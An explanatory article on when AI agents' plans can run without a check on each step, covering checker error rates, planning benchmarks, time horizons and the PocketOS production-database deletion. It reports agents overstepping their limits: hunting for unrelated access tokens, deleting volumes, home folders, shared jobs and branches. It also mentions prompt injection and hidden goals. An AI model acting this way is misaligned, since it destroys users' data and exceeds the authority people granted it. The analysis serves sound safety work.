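# Running the plans of AI agents without a check on each step: when it is justified and when it is not

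## What it means to run an agent's plan unchecked

An AI agent is a system in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, can only produce text by itself. But once an engineer connects it to a command line, a web browser or a payment service, that text can delete a file, send a message or move money. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that coding agents are the dominant kind, and that products such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor have millions of users. These agents run on the user's machine with the user's privileges.

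Whoever runs an agent has to decide whether to check the model's instructions before the software carries them out. In direct execution, the software carries out each instruction as soon as the model has written it. Alternatively, the software can wait until a checker approves the instruction. The checker may be a program, another model or a person.

### How a text generator comes to act

At a 2025 workshop, Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). For example, an administrator whose company's server is nearly full might tell an agent to "free up some disk space".

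A program called the harness passes that sentence to the model, together with a description of the tools on offer. Here there is one tool, which runs typed commands on the server. The model answers with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and the command to run, in this case a command that lists the largest folders. The harness runs it and hands the result back to the model: 60 gigabytes of old log files, 110 gigabytes of container images (packaged copies of programs that the server can start), and a 40-gigabyte folder named "backup_old". The model then writes a plan:

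1. Compress the log files older than thirty days.
2. Remove the container images that no running program uses.
3. Delete the folder "backup_old".
4. Measure the free space again.

Each line of the plan becomes one or more tool calls, the harness returns each result, and this repeats until the model signals that the task is done or the administrator stops the loop. A real session can run to hundreds of rounds, according to Zhong and colleagues.

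A step is one action that changes or reads something outside the model. A plan is a sequence of steps meant to lead from the present state to a goal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for checking agents, writes a plan as $\pi = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, where each action $a_i$ comes from the agent's set of tools and is tied to the state of the world just before it. The state matters because the same command to delete "backup_old" is harmless if someone copied the folder elsewhere last week and may be a disaster if nobody did.

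Under direct execution, the folder disappears moments after the model writes line 3. Something similar happened in July 2026 to some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a statement reposted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said the company had investigated a handful of reports of its model GPT-5.6 deleting files. To create a temporary directory, the model had tried to redefine the setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, and had then deleted the home folder itself by mistake. Most of these cases occurred in sessions with full access switched on and without a sandbox (an enclosure that limits which files a program can reach) or automatic review.

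### Plans written first and steps chosen on the way

The agent on the server wrote its whole plan after one look around. Many agents never write one. The common design here is ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, in which the model picks each step after reading the result of the last. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) gives the formal version. At turn $t$ the model receives the task and a record of everything so far,

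$$h_t = \langle r_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, r_t, a_t, o_t \rangle,$$

where $r$ is a "thought" (a passage of text about what to do next), $a$ an action and $o$ the observation that came back. From these it produces $r_{t+1}$ and $a_{t+1}$, and running the action yields $o_{t+1}$.

The two designs respond differently when a step fails. Suppose line 1 fails because the disk is too full to hold the compressed copies. A ReAct agent reads the error message and can remove the container images first; *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits the design with this kind of robustness. An agent that works through a fixed list cannot adapt this way unless its builders added a way to re-plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), which favours writing the plan first, acknowledges this limitation but says the same rigidity makes an agent more predictable and secure. It adds that a ReAct agent can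 get stuck repeating a failed action.

When an agent writes a complete plan before acting, a checker can read all of it before anything happens, whereas with a ReAct agent the checker can see only the next step.

In-between designs are also common, with a planner that writes the list and a ReAct-style executor that works through it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that in the usual form of this design, nothing in the software forces the executor to follow the plan. Even after an administrator approves the four lines above, the executor can depart from them unless the harness compares every later command with the approved plan.

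### What a check can look at

A check can be applied to an agent's plan, to a single step or to the finished work. Dantas and colleagues sorted 38 studies partly by when the check happens. In 15 it happens before the agent starts, in 8 just before each action runs, and in 6 afterwards, using the record. The rest have no fixed moment for it.

The main advantage of reading the plan is that it happens before any harm is done, and it is the only one of these checks that can catch a conflict between line 1 and line 3 before either is carried out. But the plan is vague, since a line like "Delete the folder" does not specify which path the model will put in the command.

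A check on one step covers the exact command, but none of the steps the model has yet to write. Even an exact command's effect may not be clear from its text. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks like routine installation but authorises whatever code that file contains.

The finished work is the easiest thing to judge, because the administrator can see how much space is free and what is missing. That is too late for the deleted folder, but in some kinds of work a check at the end is soon enough. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files inside a project in its "auto mode" without a check on each edit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this is because the user can review the edits afterwards through version control, which keeps earlier versions of the code.

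People seem to read plans more carefully than steps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents and 3 percent of its requests for permission to take a single step. These are not error rates, because someone may reject a sound plan after changing their mind about what they want, and most single steps are harmless. But a gap that wide is hard to explain by the quality of the proposals alone.

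### Who checks, and the two ways to be wrong

The simplest checker is a program that blocks a list of forbidden commands. Such a list can miss other ways of doing the same thing. For example, a rule against `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, does not stop a line of Python from deleting the same file. A stronger checker works from a formal description of the task, which states what each action requires, what it changes and what must never happen. It is a sound verifier if it never accepts a plan that violates this description.

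A sound verifier's guarantee covers only what is in the description. If the description omits the fact that "backup_old" holds the only copy of last year's accounts, the verifier can accept line 3 and still be sound. A sound verifier can also reject good plans, since even a program that rejects every plan is sound.

A second model can also do the checking. It reads the user's request and the proposed action and judges whether the request covers the action. This works for requests that no one has formalised, but it gives no guarantee. When the model that wrote the plan also judges it, the check is usually called self-critique. The remaining option is a human in the loop, a person who must approve the plan or step before the harness runs it. The request shown on that person's screen is called an approval prompt.

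All of these checkers can make two kinds of error. The miss rate is the share of harmful steps that a checker lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless steps that it blocks. A person who approves every step has a miss rate of 100 percent and a false-alarm rate of zero, and a program that rejects every step has the reverse.

Real checkers sit between these extremes, and improving one rate usually worsens the other. Anthropic published figures for the model that checks steps in Claude Code's auto mode. A fast first pass, tuned to block doubtful actions, stopped 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of harmful ones. Adding a slower second pass, which rechecks whatever the first flags, cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. The false-alarm figures are based on 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees, but the miss figures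 are based on only 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, so the 17 percent is much less certain.

The number of harmful steps that run also depends on how many the agent proposes, so neither rate is enough to calculate it. A checker that misses 17 percent of harmful steps lets through about 2 in every 1,000 proposed steps if 10 of them are harmful, and hardly any if the agent almost never proposes one.

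### The warning of 2024 and the reply to it

*Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues against unchecked agents, warning that "acting without the ability to plan is surely a recipe for unpleasant consequences". The group, at Arizona State University, came from automated planning, the branch of computer science that builds programs to find sequences of actions that provably reach a goal. They watched developers connect language models to tools and concluded that work on agents had confused acting with planning. A model that can call a tool can act, but this doesn't show that its series of calls will achieve what the user wanted.

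They also had an explanation for the many papers that reported success. In some, the steps hardly interacted, so any reasonable order would work. In others, people quietly repaired the plan through repeated prompting. Some of the test worlds were also "forgiving and ergodic", and much of the argument about direct execution depends on these two properties.

An environment is non-ergodic if some errors in it make certain states permanently unreachable. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of skiers, who take care not to ski down into a valley that has no lift back up.

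Where mistakes can be undone, an agent that cannot plan may still succeed, because it can read the error message and try something else. An impressive record there is weak evidence that the agent will succeed where mistakes are permanent, such as on a server that holds the only copy of the accounts. This is true however good the models are, but the claim that models cannot plan depends on which models were tested. The evidence for it came from GPT-4 and other models of 2023 and 2024, so it cannot settle how often a 2026 model's plans fail.

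Checking every step also has serious drawbacks. People hand a job to an agent so that they can do something else. If the harness stops for approval at every command, the agent sits idle whenever its user is away, and a user who stays has the tedious job of approving commands. Zhong and colleagues write that users faced with hundreds of prompts in a session approve them blindly or turn them off altogether, which programmers call "YOLO mode". Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts disabled. It also reports that business customers who moved from prompts to its automatic checker ship about 25 percent more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Fewer interruptions would be expected to increase output, but the size of the gain is uncertain because Anthropic sells the product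 and keen users may have been the first to switch.

The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. Kambhampati and colleagues also opposed having a person check every step, which they called an infeasible burden on human time. They proposed that external programs do the checking and that people help set up the task. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic checker the default for most of its individual and team customers, which removes the person from most steps but keeps a check on the risky ones. The company still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when the work touches high-stakes production systems.

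### The facts that decide a case

So the useful question is whether it is justified to run a particular agent's plans unchecked in a particular setting. The answer depends on how often the plans are wrong, how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how good the available checker is.

A plan is "wrong" if it fails, or if it succeeds by means the user would have refused. Even innocent wording can lead to the second kind. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) collected harmless-looking changes to instructions that had led agents to cause damage. In 31 of them, about 36 percent, phrases such as "clean up" or "optimize storage" had prompted the agent to delete originals or overwrite source files. The administrator's request for disk space is a similar case.

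Whether an error can be undone may depend more on the machine than on the command. Line 2 of the plan, for example, removes unused container images. If this is done carelessly on a server with an internet connection, someone has to wait for the images to download again, according to HashiCorp's *The Hidden Cost of Docker Prune Troubleshooting Challenges in Production Environments*. On a server deliberately cut off from the internet, the images cannot be downloaded, and someone has to find the original installation bundle. Zhong and colleagues gathered public reports of agents damaging files. Of the reports with a known outcome, 40 percent ended in permanent loss, partial or total, and 31 percent were easy to repair. People post about disasters more readily than about near misses, so the true share of permanent losses is probably lower.

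How often errors happen and whether they can be undone also have to be considered together. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot whose short route earns more per trip on average than the safe one, but carries a 1 percent chance each time that someone destroys the robot. Over enough trips, the robot is almost certain to be destroyed. An agent that has cleaned fifty servers without trouble may likewise run a small risk of doing permanent damage each time.

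The four-line plan can run unchecked on a test server that someone copied in full last night, because the worst outcome is an hour spent restoring the copy, and reading every command might take nearly as long. On the server with the accounts, line 3 needs a check by someone or something that can find out what the folder holds. A second model that receives only the command cannot do that, but the administrator who made the folder probably can if she reads the prompt.

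## Judging whether the plan would work

The plan for the full server fails at line 1 if the disk has no room for the compressed logs. Someone who knows how much space they need and how much is free can predict this without running the plan. Researchers in automated planning have turned this kind of reasoning into a mechanical test, and much of the evidence on how well language models plan comes from it.

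### Testing a plan against a description of the world

Planning researchers usually describe a task in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file lists the kinds of object, the facts that can be true of them and the available actions. A second file gives the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses the example of a truck that has to deliver a package from Paris to London.

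Suppose that the truck and the package both start in Paris and that a road joins the two cities. The goal is a single fact, that the package is in London. Every action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before it can run, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false:

| Step | Preconditions | Becomes false | Becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Load the package | Truck in Paris; package in Paris | Package in Paris | Package in truck |
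| 2. Drive to London | Truck in Paris; road from Paris to London | Truck in Paris | Truck in London |
| 3. Unload the package | Truck in London; package in truck | Package in truck | Package in London |

If $s$ is the set of facts that are true at some moment, an action $a$ can run when $\mathrm{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, and it changes $s$ into

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a).$$

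For an action $a$, $\mathrm{pre}(a)$ is the set of preconditions, $\mathrm{del}(a)$ is the set of facts that become false, and $\mathrm{add}(a)$ is the set of facts that become true. A plan is valid if every step can run when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal.

VAL, a validator that Richard Howey and Derek Long described in 2003, tests whether a plan would work. It starts from the initial state, checks the preconditions of the first step, updates the state and moves on to the next step.

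If the first two steps are swapped, the truck can still drive to London empty, because driving requires only that the truck is in Paris and that the road exists. But loading requires the truck and the package to be in the same city, and the truck has just left, so the validator rejects the plan at its second step. If the plan instead keeps the original order and omits only step 3, both remaining steps can run, but the package ends up in the truck in London. The validator rejects this plan too, because the final state does not meet the goal.

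These mistakes are easy to spot in a plan with three steps. In a plan with two hundred, a step may fail because of something that happened a hundred steps earlier, and a reader would have to keep track of every fact in between. A validator can track those facts in one pass through the plan. Checking a plan is much easier than finding a valid one, since a planner may have to search through an enormous number of sequences.

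The drawback is that someone has to write the description first. For the server, it would have to include how much free space compression needs and what each folder holds. An administrator who wants to free some disk space is unlikely to write all that down.

### Whether language models can plan

Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models cannot plan. Much of their evidence came from PlanBench, a set of planning tasks their group had built. On average, about 12 percent of the plans GPT-4 wrote ran without error and reached the goal.

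Scores could be higher in a single domain. In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time, GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 tasks and Claude 3 Opus solved 356. The researchers then disguised the same tasks by replacing the names of actions and objects with unrelated words. GPT-4 solved one of the disguised tasks and Claude 3 Opus solved none. Adding a worked example to the prompt raised their scores only to 26 and 8.

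Disguising a problem with new names makes no difference to a classical planner, a program that searches through possible actions using only their preconditions and effects. If the models had been working out their plans in a similar way, the new names should have lowered their scores only slightly. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were recalling plans that resembled text from their training, which was reasonable given scores so close to zero.

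OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes a long passage of reasoning before it answers, was the first model to break this pattern. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reported that it solved 97.8 percent of the ordinary Blocksworld tasks, 52.8 percent of the disguised ones, and 37.3 percent when the names were random strings. It did much worse on longer problems, solving 23.6 percent of 110 undisguised tasks that needed at least 20 steps.

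In a paper revised in 2026, Corrêa and colleagues gave newer models a harder test. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld, elevator scheduling and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and generated 45 new tasks for each. Using new tasks reduces the risk that the answers were in a model's training data. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench.

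Each model received the complete PDDL description, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. VAL checked every plan the models produced, and the researchers counted a task as solved only if the plan passed. They then repeated the whole test with all names replaced by random strings.

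| Solver | Solved out of 360, ordinary names | Solved out of 360, random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 competition. Some of the models' valid plans ran to several hundred steps, and one by GPT-5 had 1,729.

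Random strings may not disguise a task completely. In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, for example by noticing that a grid with pushable objects must be Sokoban, so memory may have helped it there. But recall of familiar domains can't explain its results on the other four, which it never recognised. On those, the random strings only reduced its score from 141 solved tasks to 134.

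The general claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date. Some of the dispute was about which systems the claim covered. Valmeekam and colleagues, from the same Arizona group, treated o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", and agreed that it planned far better than its predecessors. They also objected that nothing guaranteed that any particular plan it produced was right, and this objection applies to Gemini 3.1 Pro too.

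### Wrong plans and missing answers

Gemini 3.1 Pro left 115 of the 360 tasks unsolved. Anyone who means to run its plans directly needs to know whether it gave no plan in those cases, which would only lose the user some time, or a wrong plan that looked finished. The software would carry out a wrong plan up to the first impossible step, or complete every step without reaching the goal.

Corrêa and colleagues do not report how many of the 115 failures were wrong plans and how many were missing answers, so anywhere from zero to 32 percent of the model's plans for the ordinary tasks could have been wrong. On the disguised tasks, the model's reasoning sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (word fragments), which may have left it without an answer.

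Scorpion Maidu failed on 126 tasks, more than Gemini did, but its failures are less dangerous because a classical planner is built to return only plans that are valid for the description it was given. If it can't find a valid plan in time, it returns no plan.

Other experiments suggest that language models often present wrong plans as right. Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 Blocksworld tasks that no plan could solve. It correctly called 27 unsolvable but wrote out a full plan for 54. When random strings replaced the names in the tasks, it wrote out a full plan for 79. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones may be better at recognizing when no plan exists.

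*Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation* (Göbel, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model chosen to save money, on 102 Blocksworld tasks. In one version of the test, the model wrote a complete plan and a validator checked it. If the plan was invalid, the model started again with no hint about what had gone wrong. It could keep trying for up to 180 seconds. The model solved 65 tasks this way. On each of the other 37, it typically wrote about 15 plans, all of them invalid.

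The median number of attempts on the 65 solved tasks was two, so the first plan was valid on at most 32 of the 102 tasks. A user who ran the first plan each time would have seen at least 70 failures, even though the reported success rate was 64 percent. A success rate that includes retries depends on a validator to reject the earlier plans, and direct execution doesn't have one.

An average over many kinds of task can mislead in a similar way. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68 percent overall, but it solved all 45 tasks in a domain about collecting spanners to tighten nuts. In a domain about coordinating planetary rovers, it solved only 16 of 45, while LAMA solved 34.

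All of these tests also gave the model a complete and correct description of the world. An agent on a server has to find out the facts, and some of them may change while it works. Daneshi, Patra and colleagues met this problem in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, where they used a classical planner to arrange a trip and language-model agents to make the bookings. The planner's description covered places and means of transport but left out details such as hotel check-in times, which the agents discovered only while booking.

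Some steps in their system failed, and the agent could try again. A more serious error occurred when a step succeeded but broke the plan. For example, an agent might successfully book a flight and only later discover that it lands too late for the next booking. VAL would accept such a plan if the description contained no arrival times.

### How errors add up over a long plan

If each step of a plan succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the plan needs all $n$ steps, then the whole plan succeeds with probability

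$$P = p^n.$$

For $n = 100$, this gives 37 percent when $p = 0.99$ and 90 percent when $p = 0.999$. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right will therefore fail on most hundred-step plans, but it will succeed on most of them if its error rate is cut to a tenth. A trial on short plans can therefore be misleading. At 99 percent per step, a ten-step plan works 90 percent of the time, so an operator who watches ten of them may see only one fail.

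But real errors aren't independent. If they were, a model that got each step right 99 percent of the time would produce a valid plan as long as GPT-5's 1,729-step one about once in 35 million attempts. Even at 99.9 percent, it would succeed only 18 percent of the time. That plan was for an elevator, which repeatedly goes to a floor, lets someone in, goes to another floor and lets them out. Once a model has the pattern right, it can continue it for a very long time, but if it has misunderstood a rule, it may break that rule repeatedly. Corrêa and colleagues found that models did especially well in domains with such repetitive patterns.

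Göbel and colleagues saw something similar in Blocksworld. When Claude Haiku solved a task, its plan was usually about as short as those of a classical planner that had spent all its time looking for shorter ones. When it could not solve a task, more attempts seldom helped. Operators should therefore be careful about predicting how an agent will do on one kind of job by raising its error rate on another kind to a power.

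### Noticing and repairing errors

The formula also assumes that a single error ruins the plan. An agent that looks at the result of each step may notice the error and put it right. If it repairs a share $r$ of its errors, and the repairs cause no new ones, the chance of success becomes

$$P = \bigl(1 - (1-p)(1-r)\bigr)^n.$$

If each step has a $p = 0.99$ chance of succeeding and the agent has an $r = 0.9$ chance of repairing each error, a hundred-step plan succeeds 90 percent of the time. An agent that made a tenth as many errors and repaired none would succeed equally often. With $r = 0.5$, the plan succeeds 61 percent of the time.

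An agent can repair an error only if the error leaves some sign, the agent reads that sign correctly, and the earlier state is recoverable. When the log compression fails, the agent gets an error message and nothing is lost. If the agent deletes the wrong folder, the command reports success, so the agent gets no sign that anything is wrong. Even if it finds out later, it may have no copy to restore.

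Göbel and colleagues also tested how feedback on each step affects planning. Claude Haiku chose one action at a time in a simulator, received the new positions of the blocks after every move, and could go back to the start at any time. It solved 68 of the 102 tasks, against 65 when it wrote whole plans, but used 5.7 times as many tokens for each task it solved. Since the researchers ran each task only once, the difference of three tasks could easily be luck.

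This is surprising, because coding agents seem to benefit greatly from seeing the results of their actions. Göbel and colleagues suggest that the kind of feedback explains the difference. A failing software test shows a coding agent that something is wrong and often where. The simulator only confirmed that a move was legal, and a legal move can still lead away from the goal. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They propose to do so by having the simulator report how far the agent is from the goal.

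The comparison also understates the value of feedback in general, because the version that wrote whole plans got feedback too. It could try again after a validator rejected a wrong plan, whereas under direct execution its first plan would have counted.

With step-by-step feedback, the model also made a new kind of mistake, deciding on six tasks that no solution existed and stopping early. It had found valid plans for four of those tasks when it wrote whole plans.

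Judging whether the goal is still within reach may be a separate ability from judging the next move. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave 1,040 planning questions to small open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Larger models, and models that reasoned at length before answering, did better on questions about whether an action was possible in a given state or what it would change. Size and extra reasoning made little difference on questions about which states the agent could ever reach, or which facts must be true at some point in every successful plan.

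Huang and colleagues did not test the largest models, so those models may not have this weakness. If they do, an agent using one could get nearly every step right and still not notice that its actions have led to a dead end. In a simulator, the agent can start over. For agents working outside a simulator, Daneshi and colleagues recommend planning from the start to avoid dead ends.

### From time horizons to reliability

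Real jobs rarely divide into countable steps, so some researchers measure a task's length by the time a person would need. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)*, Thomas Kwa and colleagues at the research organisation METR gave agents tasks in software engineering and related fields that take people from seconds to many hours. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Success depends on the final result, so an agent that notices and repairs its errors along the way can still succeed.

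Someone who wants to run an agent unchecked will usually need better than a 50 percent chance of success. METR found that the 80 percent horizon is four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. An agent that succeeds half the time on eight-hour tasks would then succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 80 minutes to two hours. The gap has persisted in newer models. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) fitted curves to METR's later data and found that the 80 percent horizon was at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon for nine of the ten strongest models.

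At the University of Oxford, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the first results. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance, and the 50 percent horizon $T_{50}$ is its half-life:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. According to the formula, the tasks an agent can complete 80 percent of the time are about a third as long as those it can complete 50 percent of the time, and the tasks it can complete 99 percent of the time are about a seventieth as long. Ord took the rough fit as a hint that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one makes the whole task fail, and that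 agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

People's success rates seem to fall more slowly as tasks get longer. In METR's data, people succeeded on about 50 percent of tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant rate of failure would have reduced this to about 6 percent at 12 hours, but it was still above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier errors. He also pointed out that the data combine people of different ability, which would slow the decline even if nobody corrected any errors.

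Agents also turned out to depart from the simple formula. In February 2026, after a new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that an agent's risk of failing probably falls as a task goes on. For a given 50 percent horizon, a falling risk means that more of the failures happen early, so short tasks are less reliable than the half-life formula predicts.

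Zhao objects that METR's curve can't show what happens within a task. If an agent had a half-life of 16 hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, its overall success rate would be 49 percent on two-hour tasks and 42 percent on four-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would have predicted 24 percent for the four-hour tasks. The risk of failure would seem to fall with time, even though it is constant for each kind of task, because almost all the long tasks that succeed are of the easier kind.

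Zhao then compared repeated runs of the same tasks, which do give some information about whether the risk changes as a task goes on. The risk did not clearly fall for any model, and it may have risen for some. These results depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

The disagreement matters most when a user needs high reliability. For the agent with the eight-hour horizon, the half-life formula gives a 99 percent horizon of about 7 minutes, while the more flexible curve, with the typical shape that Ord reports, gives about 25 seconds. Ord calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain", and METR says it has too few tasks to measure even the 95 percent horizon with confidence. METR's tasks are also tidier than much real work, because a program can score all of them. METR noticed that agents still struggled when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out information.

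A published horizon is therefore a weak basis for deciding whether to run a particular job unchecked. Trying the job several times on a copy may be more useful. Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that when METR ran an agent repeatedly on a task, the runs all ended the same way in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs had been independent. An agent that has correctly cleaned up five copies of the same server will probably manage the sixth, but those five successes are much weaker evidence about how it would handle a server with different folders.

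## Judging whether the plan stays within what was asked

A plan can reach its goal by means that nobody would have approved. Suppose the agent on the full server finds a colleague's password in an old script, uses it to log in to the company's file server, and moves the folder "backup_old" there. This frees disk space without deleting any files. A validator that compares the final state with the goal would accept this plan, but the administrator would object to the agent using someone else's password.

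A plan works if it leads to the right state, but whether it stays within what the user asked also depends on the steps it takes to get there. One of two plans that end in the same state can therefore overstep the request while the other does not.

The wording of a request is seldom enough to judge whether a plan stays within it. The administrator asked for disk space without naming any command, so the agent chooses every command. Anthropic distinguishes actions the user authorised from actions merely related to the user's goal. It does not take "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a program's code) as permission to delete a whole batch of them, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction. This is a strict reading, since many programmers who ask "can we fix this?" probably do want the repair.

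### Four causes of harmful steps

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved, and built the automatic checker in Claude Code's auto mode to stop such behavior. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous step.

The first is overeager initiative, in which the agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from the log, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task. Instead of asking for permission, it searched through settings and configuration files for other access tokens (strings of characters that work like passwords). Someone may have issued those tokens for a different job. Anthropic notes that such steps are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving.

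An agent can also make an honest mistake about what a step will affect, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy. In one example from the log, a user typed "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs on a group of shared computers, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic does not give a cause for this example, but a wrong guess about who owned the job fits best.

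The third cause is planted instructions, usually called prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in a file or web page, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. Anthropic gives no example from its log, but Zhong and colleagues found planted instructions in 21 of their 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In some of those cases, the agent leaked secrets or gave the attacker lasting access to the machine.

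The last possibility is that a model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic says it does not currently see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release. An incident log provides only limited evidence about this, because a model with a hidden goal might take steps that look like ordinary work.

Someone who sees only the step usually can't tell what caused it. A search for access tokens looks the same whether the agent is overeager or is following an attacker's instructions. Anthropic therefore blocks the step in all four cases.

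### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which held the live data of those customers. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described the sequence the next day:

1. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes before customers see them.
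2. It ran into a credential mismatch, which is a problem with login details.
3. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. It looked for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains.
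5. It sent Railway a single request containing the token and the volume's identification number. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

The volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds. According to Crane, Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

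News reports differ on how much data PocketOS lost in the end. Techzine wrote that the company could not fully recover data from the previous few months, and The Indian Express, in *‘No warning, no confirmation’*, described significant gaps. Both accounts match Crane's first post, which he wrote before Railway had recovered anything.

Later reports describe a much better outcome. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported that Crane posted an update on the Sunday saying Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper confirmed the time. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), said the data was recovered "apparently in full". Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has all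 its data back.

PC Gamer's *Here we go again* differs slightly, reporting that Railway recovered "a more recent backup". If that backup was made some hours before the deletion, it would lack the latest bookings, so PocketOS may have lost a little data. But Crane and Railway agree that the recovery succeeded, and reports of a lasting three-month gap are probably out of date.

Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether the backups were ever gone. Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable on Railway's website, and that Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disaster. Crane did not know this, and more than 30 hours after the deletion Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

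### The agent or the permissions

On one reading of the case, the agent was at fault. Crane says he had written explicit safety rules into the project's settings, and that Cursor's standard instructions also warn the model against destructive commands. The agent deleted the volume anyway, using a token that nobody had given it for this task. Crane was also paying for what he considered the best model on sale, so he rejects the reply that he should have used a better one. Cooper called the agent a "rogue customer AI". Abdelwahab argues that a person who types a command knows why, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of the task that can drift.

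The other reading is that permissions and infrastructure were at fault. A token made for managing web domains could also delete production storage. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict it, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but Railway had not made it obvious which kind to choose. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website could undo it within 48 hours. The older interface the agent used had no such grace period until Railway added one after the accident.

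A commentary published on Mondaq, a legal analysis site, takes this second side. It argues that any employee or contractor with the same access could have taken the same foolish shortcut. It also faults PocketOS for not requiring a person to approve destructive commands. Crane mostly blames Cursor and Railway, and wrote that the rules in a model's prompt are "advisory, not enforcing".

Both readings can be right, because either of two changes would have prevented the loss. The agent's request would have failed if the token had worked only for domains, and the agent would not have used the token if it had stopped at the credential problem and asked. The second reading is more useful to operators, who can replace a token in minutes but cannot retrain the model.

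Narrower permissions can't solve the whole problem, though, because an agent needs some dangerous abilities for legitimate work. In another case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Permission to delete old branches on the server would have allowed that command, whatever the user had meant.

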